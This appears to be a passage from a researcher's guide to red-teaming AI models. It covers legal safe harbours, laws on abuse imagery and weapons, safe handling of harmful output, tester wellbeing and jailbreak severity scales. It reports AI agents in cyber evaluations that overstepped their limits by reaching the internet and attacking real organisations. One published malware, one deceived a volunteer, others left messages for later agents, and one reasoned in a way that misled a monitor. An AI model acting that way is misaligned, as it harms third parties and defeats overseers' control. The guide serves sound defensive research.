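If terms and account bans are the main obstacle, the companies that impose them can remove it by offering a safe harbour. This is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers voluntarily offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from being sued, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts. The technical safe harbour matters because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study with an automatic ban.

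Their most important condition concerns who decides what good faith means. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to their own "sole discretion". Longpre and colleagues objected, with good reason. A company with an embarrassing flaw would be deciding whether the person who found it deserved protection, and a researcher could not know the answer before starting.

In 2025, 34 authors, again including Longpre, published *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Longpre and Appel, it proposes that companies publish rules of engagement for testers and refrain from legal action unless they have evidence that a researcher broke those rules. This puts the burden of proof on the company. The paper also calls for these programmes to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, which would close the gap in the Justice Department's policy. Farid Johnson, policy director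 at the Knight First Amendment Institute, says the group wants to *require* providers to offer safe harbours, which would go further than the voluntary promises of 2024.

The 2024 proposal protects researchers only if they follow established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. The 2025 paper adds a checklist for testers and a standard form for reporting flaws. Neither allows researchers to publish whatever they find as soon as they find it.

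A company can now adopt ready-made wording. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties and other reporting programmes for companies, launched a safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised and refrain from legal action over it
- exempt that research, within limits, from restrictive terms of service
- support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

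HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to the scheme, sets out the rules. The scheme covers attempts to get past a model's safety measures and research into unintended outputs, as well as conventional security testing. It defines good faith in nearly the same way as the Justice Department's policy. If the company and the researcher disagree about whether work was done in good faith, they should look to common practice in the field, and the company can't withdraw protection retroactively. The guide advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

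This answers the objection about sole discretion fairly well, at least on paper. However, the commitments listed in HackerOne's announcement do not explicitly include keeping accounts open, so a researcher should ask about that separately. Each company also has to switch on the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for software is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that does not show that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour. Researchers can check whether a company has adopted it by looking for a badge on the company's programme page. Even then, the safe harbour does not add to the systems that the company has opened to testing.

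A company also cannot give permission to test systems that belong to someone else. HackerOne limits the safe harbour to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If one of the firms in the email study had built its assistant on another developer's model, it could permit tests of its own product. The model's developer, however, would have made no such promise and might still close an account or object to the prompts.

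A developer's promise can't bind prosecutors, but it can affect whether there is a crime to prosecute. Unauthorised access is a crime because the owner has not given permission, so a clear statement of permission greatly helps a researcher's defence. But if the law forbids somebody to create certain content, such as an image, the developer's permission is no defence.

### Child sexual abuse imagery in American law

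Federal law on child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, covers images of real children, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from images of a real child. A separate statute covers obscene images more broadly, including drawings.

None of these laws contains a general exception for research. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without showing them to anyone else. That might help someone who came across an image by accident, but a systematic test of an image generator could pass the limit within minutes. The defence doesn't cover charges of production or distribution. Federal law also punishes attempts, so a tester who deliberately asks for an illegal image may be liable even if the model refuses.

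Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, has studied what this means for AI companies and set out the American legal framework for computer-generated abuse imagery in a 2024 paper. Lawfare, introducing an interview with her about the paper, noted that the question of which kinds of generated imagery are illegal is complex. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that was neither obscene nor made with real children, and Congress rewrote the statute the following year. Testers can hardly rely on such distinctions, because they don't know before the model answers whether an image will resemble a real child or whether a jury would find it obscene.

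Pfefferkorn later recommended that Congress create a safe harbour for companies that test their models for this material. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports her reasoning that tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so the law should encourage those companies to make them as safe as they can. In January 2026, after the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent, she wrote an article calling for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*, a page listing her press appearances. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the article, in which she argued that the law neither adequately protects well-meaning testers nor properly distinguishes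 them from malicious users, and that this frightens companies out of testing.

Prosecutors might well decline to charge a careful company, but its lawyers are unlikely to advise relying on that when the offence is among the most serious in the criminal code. The danger of a safe harbour is that an offender could claim to be a tester. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting only organisations that register beforehand and keep records, though this would exclude most independent researchers.

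### Authorised testers in Britain

Britain has chosen to authorise testing in advance. Its law already forbids people to create, possess or distribute AI-generated child abuse images, according to the UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act (2026). People charged with possessing indecent photographs of children have a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason, but that defence doesn't cover making them, and a researcher who prompts an image model to produce such images is likely to be making them.

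In November 2025 the UK government announced that it would let approved organisations test whether AI models can generate child abuse images. Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies wanting to test their models are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". He argued that developers therefore couldn't tell when safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

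The bill before Parliament already contained a power to authorise tests of image generators for child abuse material. The amendment replaced it with a wider power that also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and guidance on abusing children. The offence concerning guidance matters most for language models, because a person can commit it with text alone. American child pornography statutes cover visual depictions, so they do not apply to a model that writes only text, though obscenity law may.

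The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and the testing provisions came into force on 29 June. Section 111 only gives ministers the power to make regulations creating a defence for people they have authorised to test. They appear not to have made any yet. Until ministers make regulations and authorise testers under them, a researcher who makes illegal material in a test has no new protection.

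Under the system set out in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without returning to Parliament. They can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The Home Office wanted this flexibility because the technology changes quickly and a delay in approving testers could leave a gap in testing.

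Whether a university could carry out this testing depends largely on conditions that nobody has published. The Act refers to authorised "persons", so an academic team could in principle qualify, but it might struggle to pay the fees or meet security requirements written with large developers in mind. The power also permits testing but does not require it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought more needed to be done.

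The Act also creates offences that concern the model itself. One will make it a crime to possess or supply a program made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the Act. The government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. It could still apply to a researcher who downloads one of those models to study it, which is one reason for having authorised testers.

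Since June, it has also been a crime under section 99 of the Act to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images, if a reasonable person would consider that this was its intended use. This could affect somebody who retrains an open-weight image model to show how easily its safeguards can be removed, and then shares the result. There is a defence for people who took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the generator to make such images without consent, and another for acts done to prevent or investigate crime. But the section 99 offence is not on the list of offences that the testing defence can cover. Unless ministers add it, even an authorised tester would have to rely on the other two defences.

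### Testing without making illegal material

Most researchers will have to rely on lawful tests. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, recommends lawful proxies, which are requests similar enough to the illegal ones to test the same safeguards, but whose answers the tester may lawfully see. Testers can use these to check whether a safeguard still works in other languages or over a long conversation. The guidance also recommends involving lawyers, as well as child-safety specialists, who know how offenders behave and which proxies are realistic.

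Testing with a proxy can mislead. If a developer has trained a separate classifier for child abuse material, a safeguard that fails on a neighbouring subject may still work on child abuse material, or the reverse. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that legal limits reduce what testing can reveal. A paper based on proxies should report that a safeguard failed on the proxy and leave open whether the model would have produced the illegal material.

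Researchers can also examine a model's training data instead of its output. When David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory investigated the LAION-5B dataset, he used software to compare digital fingerprints of its images with those of known abuse material. Child-protection specialists helped verify the matches. He didn't need to generate anything, or to collect the images and look through them. The method finds only material that somebody has already identified, and few commercial developers let outsiders search their training data.

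A researcher who has downloaded a text model's weights can calculate how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal, without letting it write the answer. This measures how willing the model is to comply, but gives little evidence of what it would go on to produce. With image models, any request aimed at illegal content could still be a criminal attempt. An independent researcher with good, lawfully obtained evidence of a problem can take it to the developer or, once Britain has authorised testers, to one of them for confirmation.

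Even a lawful test can produce an illegal image by accident. The Tech Coalition advises teams to agree on procedures and reporting routes before they start. It says that companies must report illegal material found in testing to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. Companies can use the coalition's report template to explain that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind, so that investigators don't waste time looking for one. A university team should ask its lawyers in advance whom to call and whether it may keep any of the material, since rules written for companies may not protect an individual researcher.

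### Weapons, terrorism and export control

Merely possessing text about weapons, by contrast, is seldom a crime in the United States. Federal law forbids people to teach or distribute instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction if they intend the instructions to be used in a violent crime or know that the recipient intends this. A researcher who records a model's answer to report it has no such intention. However, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the government has claimed that this applies even to designs that private citizens work out for themselves.

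Under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, a person can commit an offence by collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even with no plan to use it. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and Parliament specified in 2019 that academic research can count as one. This defence is broader than any the law offers for making abuse images, but an independent tester with no university may find it harder to show that the work was academic. The legal protection for authorised testers covers no terrorism offences, so they would need to rely on the same defence.

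Export controls restrict who may receive certain technical information. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the same laboratory. The government can also restrict access to a model, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5. Published information and fundamental research intended for publication generally fall outside the ordinary controls. A team that withholds its most dangerous results may lose this exclusion, because it may no longer be able to claim that it intends to publish them. Before emailing those results to a collaborator abroad, the team should ask its university's export-control office whether it needs a licence.

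## Handling harmful output in the laboratory

A lawful test can still leave weapon instructions, abusive text or strangers' addresses on a researcher's laptop. The developer's filters can no longer block that text, so the researcher has to control who sees it. To limit how much harmful text it must protect, a team should work out before its first prompt the minimum output needed to prove the flaw.

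### How little output is enough

How much harmful output a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. If it only wants to show that a safeguard fails, the first few sentences of an answer are usually enough, because by then the model has either declined or begun to comply. The team can cap the length of each answer so that it never receives the rest. A team that wants to show that an answer would help somebody make a weapon needs the whole answer and somebody qualified to judge it. A jailbreak study usually doesn't need to make that claim.

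Measuring how often a jailbreak works takes more output, because the team has to repeat its requests. For a jailbreak that works about half the time, 100 attempts give a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Halving that margin takes 400 attempts. A developer will respond in much the same way to a rate of 55% as to one of 50%, so the team can decide in advance to stop at 100. It can also score the repeats, keep one or two examples and discard the rest of the text immediately.

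Researchers can often use a harmless stand-in for harmful output. Parikh and colleagues recovered invented records instead of real people's, and the Tech Coalition's lawful proxies serve a similar purpose for images that are illegal to make. A researcher who gets an AI assistant to run a stranger's code can have that code display a greeting, since a destructive program would have run in the same way. The greeting doesn't show how much damage a destructive program could have done, but the researcher can find that out by listing the files and accounts the assistant had permission to use, without accessing any of them.

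A model may still reproduce real data, such as a stranger's phone number. One confirmed match is enough to show that the leak exists, and each further number collected exposes another person. Lent and colleagues discuss a harder case, devised by Kohno and colleagues, in which a breach exposes the user data of an AI employment tool. Researchers could use the leaked data to check whether the tool is biased, which might help many job applicants, but the people whose data leaked never agreed to that use. Researchers could avoid this conflict by testing the tool with invented applications, if they can still submit them.

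The team should also write down what will count as proof and who will stop the testing, because people who have just got a jailbreak to work want to see what else it will do. If another customer's files or a real person's records appear, the session should end immediately, even if the plan allows more attempts.

### Storage, access and deletion

Harmful output belongs in encrypted storage separate from the project's other files, so that nobody shares it accidentally along with the project folder. Each output gets a number, and the team's working spreadsheet holds the number and the score but not the text. Most of the team will never need to open the output. Those who do should have individual logins, so that a log can record who opened which file and when, and somebody has to read the log from time to time. Encryption protects the output if someone steals the laptop, but it doesn't stop a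 colleague with legitimate access from pasting a paragraph into an email.

Without a deletion date, people put off deciding whether to delete harmful output. The team needs the output until the developer has reproduced the flaw and tested a repair, and perhaps until reviewers have asked their questions. The team could set the date at 90 days after the developer closes the report, and let one named person postpone it in writing.

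After a team deletes harmful output, other researchers can't check the scores against the original text, and they may be unable to generate it again because companies change and retire hosted models. Deletion is still justified for weapon instructions. The team can ask an outsider to rescore a sample before the deletion, then keep the scores, the scoring rules and the exact name of the model. A longer retention period is easier to defend for rude but harmless text. The reporting rules and legal advice described earlier apply to illegal material, whatever deletion date the team has set.

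The record of a deletion should state which outputs the team deleted, where every copy was, who removed them and on what day. Writing it tends to reveal forgotten copies, such as those in a synchronised folder or a nightly backup, which may keep a deleted file for months. If the team encrypted the output with a key used for nothing else, it can make any surviving backups unreadable by destroying every copy of the key.

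### How output escapes

Encrypted storage does not protect copies of harmful output that are sent elsewhere for scoring. Researchers with thousands of answers to score often use another language model, which usually runs on a different company's computers. That company then receives every harmful answer in the study. It may keep the answers, and its safeguards may flag the researcher's account. Using an open-weight model on the team's own machine avoids this, although it may score less accurately. Human graders hired through a crowdsourcing site pose a similar problem, since they read the answers at home on computers the team knows nothing about.

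Software also copies harmful output automatically. Cloud services log requests, crash reports include whatever the program was processing, and research notebooks save displayed results. Some antivirus products send suspicious files to their manufacturer, and these can include malicious code that the team was trying to keep private. A team can look for these copies by sending a harmless but unusual phrase through its whole system and then searching every log and backup for it.

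Code repositories also keep old versions of files, so if a team makes a private repository public, readers may be able to recover files the team had deleted. It is safer to start a new repository for publication and copy in only what the team has checked.

Text that reaches the public web can end up in the training data of later models. Some benchmark authors put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and exclude them, but this works only if developers look for the string and nobody has removed it. Chatbot providers may also train on customers' conversations unless the customer opts out. Developers can also train by accident on material they mean to exclude. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of training runs to include the model's written reasoning, which the company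 works hard to keep out.

### Checking whether a dangerous answer would work

A fluent answer about a chemical weapon can leave out a step, give the wrong quantity or describe something that doesn't exist. Software that checks for detail and the absence of a refusal won't detect these errors, so results that no expert has reviewed tend to overstate the danger. Suppose a classifier counts 300 of 1,000 answers as successful, and a chemist who reads 30 of the 300 finds that six would work. The best estimate is then 60 dangerous answers, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 30 to 110. A lay reader can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a short, dull answer that contains the one fact a trained chemist was missing.

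Few people can do this checking, because they have to know the field well and be free to discuss it. A university team may not know anyone who qualifies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that state evaluators have expertise in judging national-security risks that others lack. But a government specialist may be unable to explain a verdict, in which case the researchers have to accept it without an explanation or leave it out.

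The check should spread as little knowledge as possible. The expert needs to see the answers but not the jailbreak that produced them, and can read them on an isolated machine that allows no copying. The team needs to know whether an answer would work, but not how to fix one that wouldn't, since a corrected answer would be more dangerous than the original. Nobody should test the instructions by following them. If two experts are available, they should score the answers separately so that the team can see how much the scores depend on the expert.

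According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a completed task proves that a system can do at least that much, but it is unclear how far the capability carries over to another setting. A biologist can confirm that a model's procedure is correct without knowing whether a beginner could carry it out. That is a question about uplift, and answering it takes evidence about what people do with the model's help. A team with no expert can still report that the safeguard failed, but it shouldn't describe the output as dangerous.

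Cyber output is easier to check because a specialist can run the code and see what happens. But a model can succeed by cheating, so someone has to look at how it solved a challenge before counting the result as skill. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### When the output is code or an agent

Generated code can do damage when it runs, so researchers can store it as plain text, under a file name that no program will open by mistake, and run it only on a disposable machine with no network connection. Agents, which are language models that can run programs and use websites by themselves, need more containment because they may act on their own output before anyone has read it.

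Evaluators test agents' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which they hide a piece of information on a computer and ask the agent to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during such exercises and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 runs, which it began after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

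In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's automatic scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the target as real in its written reasoning.

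In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had missed it because the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The runs in the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which would have left plenty of time for somebody to notice and stop them.

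AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet during 10 of 122 runs of one evaluation in late July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

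By these figures, Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is high enough to matter to anyone planning a similar test, but it is a poor guide to other uses. To measure everything the models could do, Anthropic and AISI had both switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

| | Anthropic and its partner | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | A misconfiguration left it open, although the prompts told the models there was none | Staff switched it on so that agents could download tools |
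| Limits in the prompt | Prompts did not specify which systems the models could attack | Prompts did not rule out deceiving people or using the internet for other purposes |
| The task | In some runs the models could not reach the intended target | In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible |
| Discovery | Anthropic found the incidents months later, in a review of old runs | Security staff noticed unusual traffic up to three days after the behaviour began |

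AISI's agents also contaminated one another's tests. One of them left messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what remained.

### What the evaluators changed

AISI now wants a specific justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. An update on 1 October described the security changes AISI had made so far and the work still to do.

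Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, moved high-risk ones to stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment. It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and verify this before each one begins. If a test does need the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its limits.
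- Before the real test, ask the model to try to escape from the environment, under close supervision and with no internet connection.
- Confirm that the challenge has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it.
- Specify the permitted targets and actions in the prompt, as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that breaks the rules.

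The advice about instructions follows directly from the July incidents. If a prompt includes "You do not have internet access" but someone has left a connection open, the model has reason to treat a real website as simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when there is a connection.

Anthropic has become less confident that better prompts would have been enough to prevent the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After further tests, it concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version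 of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for a test that relies on the model's restraint.

Monitoring has a related weakness. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but that monitors reading the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's argument that nothing was real had misled the monitor too. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on cases it already knew about. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that a METR report on Anthropic published in November is separate from that inquiry.

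A small laboratory can't copy all of this, but it can easily take the most useful precaution, which is to disconnect the test machine from the network and then try to reach an outside website from it. The machine should also contain no real passwords and no clues to who is running the test. When AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Emailing those details to a stranger would itself have been a leak.

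### The people who read the output

Somebody still has to read some of what the models produce. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teamers are at risk not only from seeing unpleasant material but also from helping to create it. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda may have to imitate a racist. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which red teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and guilt, and some said they felt worse about themselves as they became better at the job.

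Pendse and colleagues suggest that people can feel guilty about deceiving a machine. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she made a mistake. The volunteers knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. Those who only exchanged text with her also reacted, though less strongly.

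*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming. Not everyone suffers from the work, since participants in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Interviews can show that the harm occurs but not how common it is.

More research exists on content moderators, who review what people post on social media. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports a survey of moderators at one company, with an 80% response rate, and compares the results with an earlier study. In both, between a quarter and a third of moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe range for psychological distress, compared with 17% of students in another study. Moderators who saw distressing content every day reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. Pendse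 and colleagues cite a much higher figure for moderate to severe distress, 93.1% of 188 moderators. This figure is hard to reconcile with the other surveys, and the lower range is the safer basis for planning.

Moderators are an imperfect comparison for researchers, because they may review thousands of items a day for years, while a doctoral student may read a few hundred answers in a month. But the student also has to think of the requests, and may have no employer-funded counselling. The link with frequency of exposure is the most useful finding for a research team, because the team can control how much each person reads. The link is only a correlation, since a survey taken at one time can't rule out other differences between the groups.

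Most of the measures that Pendse and colleagues recommend come from other occupations, and they did not test them on red teamers. The case for each one differs:

- **Rotation.** Research on exhausted social workers led to the advice that managers should vary each person's cases. For a research team there is a second reason. Moderators become desensitised over time, and a reader who has stopped reacting to threats may score the last fifty as milder than the first fifty.
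- **Blurring.** A reviewer can often classify a picture from a small, grey or blurred version. With text this helps less, because the reviewer has to read it, but software can hide slurs and names until somebody chooses to see them.
- **Opt-outs.** People differ in what upsets them, and a person who has been threatened may not want to score threats. A student may not feel able to refuse a supervisor, so someone other than the supervisor should handle these requests, without asking for a reason.
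- **Counselling.** OpenAI's account of its outside red teaming mentions mental health resources as well as fair pay and informed consent. Contractors often have no health benefits from the company they work for, and volunteers depend on whatever the organisers provide.

After playing a difficult role, actors talk it through together and take deliberate steps to leave it behind. Red teamers also play a role, so they can do the same, and they can use a separate computer account for their hostile role. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the flaws that testers find, but Pendse and colleagues suggest that the agreements may not prevent testers from discussing how the work made them feel.

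### A handling plan for 2,000 outputs

Suppose a team of four wants to know whether a jailbreak makes a hosted chatbot write threats, fraudulent messages and advice on dangerous chemistry. It has 100 requests, translates them into five languages and sends each version four times, which makes 2,000 outputs. The study is invented. The plan might read:

1. We will cap each answer at 100 words, use invented people as the targets of threats, and ask only chemistry questions whose answers are in ordinary textbooks. If a real person's details appear, we will stop and tell the developer.
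2. A classifier on our own computer will screen all 2,000 outputs and record whether the model complied. We will send nothing to an outside grader.
3. Two of us will each read a random 5% sample, or 100 outputs, making 200 readings. Each will read at most 20 a day, with threats and fraud mixed together and slurs hidden until the reader clicks on them. Either can skip an output or withdraw, and a third colleague has agreed to take over. The university's counselling service knows about the study.
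4. The outputs will stay on one encrypted drive that three named people can open. The fourth will check the access log every Friday.
5. We will delete the outputs and destroy the key 90 days after the developer closes our report, and file a signed record of both.

The plan does not specify whether the two readers should see the same outputs. If they do, the team learns how often the readers disagree but checks only half as much of the classifier's work. Suppose the classifier passed ten outputs it should have flagged, scattered at random among the 2,000.

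| Outputs read by both people | Different outputs read | Chance of missing all ten errors | Most errors that could remain if the readers find none, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 57 |
| 20 | 180 | 39% | 31 |
| 0 | 200 | 35% | 28 |

An overlap of 20 is a reasonable compromise because it gives the team a rough idea of how much the readers disagree and reduces coverage only slightly. Even then, the readers could find no errors while 31 remain in the collection.

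The real risk is probably worse than the table suggests, because the table assumes that errors are scattered and that readers recognise every one they see. If the classifier fails on one request in one language, only four outputs are affected, and the readers have a 69% chance of seeing none of them. If neither reader knows Turkish, they can't check the Turkish sample. The classifier and the readers may also miss the same thing, such as a threat phrased in unfamiliar slang. Two answers that look harmless separately may be harmful together, and the readers will miss this if each sees only one.

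Checking a sample of the collected outputs cannot reveal one that was never collected. Anthropic's first review missed its fourth incident for this reason. The team can check for missing outputs by comparing its files with the chatbot provider's bill. If the bill lists 2,140 requests and the drive holds 2,000 outputs, the team still has 140 to find.

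## Judging how serious a flaw is, with the Claude Fable 5 dispute as a case

A team that has accounted for all its outputs can report how often a jailbreak worked, but the developer also needs to know how serious the flaw is. A jailbreak that works once in fifty attempts can be more serious than one that works nine times in ten, if the first produces a way into a hospital's computers and the second produces only information found in library books. Security teams grade ordinary software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI companies had no equivalent in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the public lost access to a new model for nearly three weeks.

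The existence of a jailbreak is weak evidence of danger, because every model probably has some. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. A severity scale therefore has to separate serious jailbreaks from minor ones.

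### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July 2026 and appears not to have released a finished version. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

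To find the level, a grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is another name for uplift. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, if misuse would have severe consequences. The score drops if the attacker has to be an expert to tell the useful answers from the useless ones.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
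- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack once they know the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and records CJS-0. Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might do so, for example, because a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, because the weakness will take a long time to fix, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two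 of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they stand for. Multiplying seems natural here because a powerful jailbreak does little damage if nobody can find it. If each extra point on any axis meant four times the risk, two extra points would mean sixteen times the risk, whether they came from one axis or two. A score of zero would still stand for some risk, just as the logarithm of one is zero, so a jailbreak with no capability gain needs a special rule to bring its result down to zero. This reading assumes that a point is worth the same on every axis, and Anthropic has offered no evidence of that in the draft.

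Because discoverability counts toward severity, researchers can raise a jailbreak's severity by talking about it. A technique may score 0 on discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is on social media. This is sensible as an estimate of urgency, but a grader who gives 0 for confidentiality is assuming that nobody else will find the technique. Researchers usually justify looking for jailbreaks on the opposite assumption, that attackers would find them anyway.

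### Capability gain and the date of the assessment

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available to attackers at the time of grading, including scanners, public hacking software and other companies' models. Its example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because an attacker could have used the vulnerability against systems whose owners had never heard of it. If somebody got the same output from a jailbroken model today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

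A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that the grader used for comparison. It can also fall when nothing has been repaired. Suppose a jailbreak gives attackers a capability in March that no other tool offers, and in June a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Anyone who grades the jailbreak again in June can put its capability gain at zero, although it works as well as ever. If the rival's model is open-weight, the change is permanent. (The rule against lowering a level presumably applies within one assessment, or the Log4Shell example would make no sense.) The new grade correctly describes what the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing options, but it is a poor guide to whether the developer should repair the flaw. If every developer compares itself with the others, none of them has a reason to fix a capability that attackers can get from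 all their models.

Graders can also make the comparison on problems that are too easy. If a weaker model finds the same vulnerabilities as a jailbroken one, this proves only that they were easy to find. To learn what the jailbreak adds, the grader has to test it on problems that the weaker model fails.

### Other ways to grade a jailbreak

On 26 June, a few days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed four axes for the US government to use: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, which has no equivalent on the CJS scale, records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a score from 0 to 10 to help a bounty programme rank the jailbreaks that researchers submit.

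| What the grader asks | Draft CJS scale | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the output? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Dangerousness of outputs |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within one field or across several | Flexibility across subjects |
| Does it last through long or autonomous work? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
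| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion | No separate axis |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | No separate axis |
| How many models and companies does it affect? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Breadth of impact |

The CJS scale should include depth, meaning how long a jailbreak keeps working. An attacker who has to jailbreak the model again at every step needs much more patience than one whose jailbreak lasts through a day of autonomous hacking. Graders could account for this under ease of weaponization, but they might do so inconsistently.

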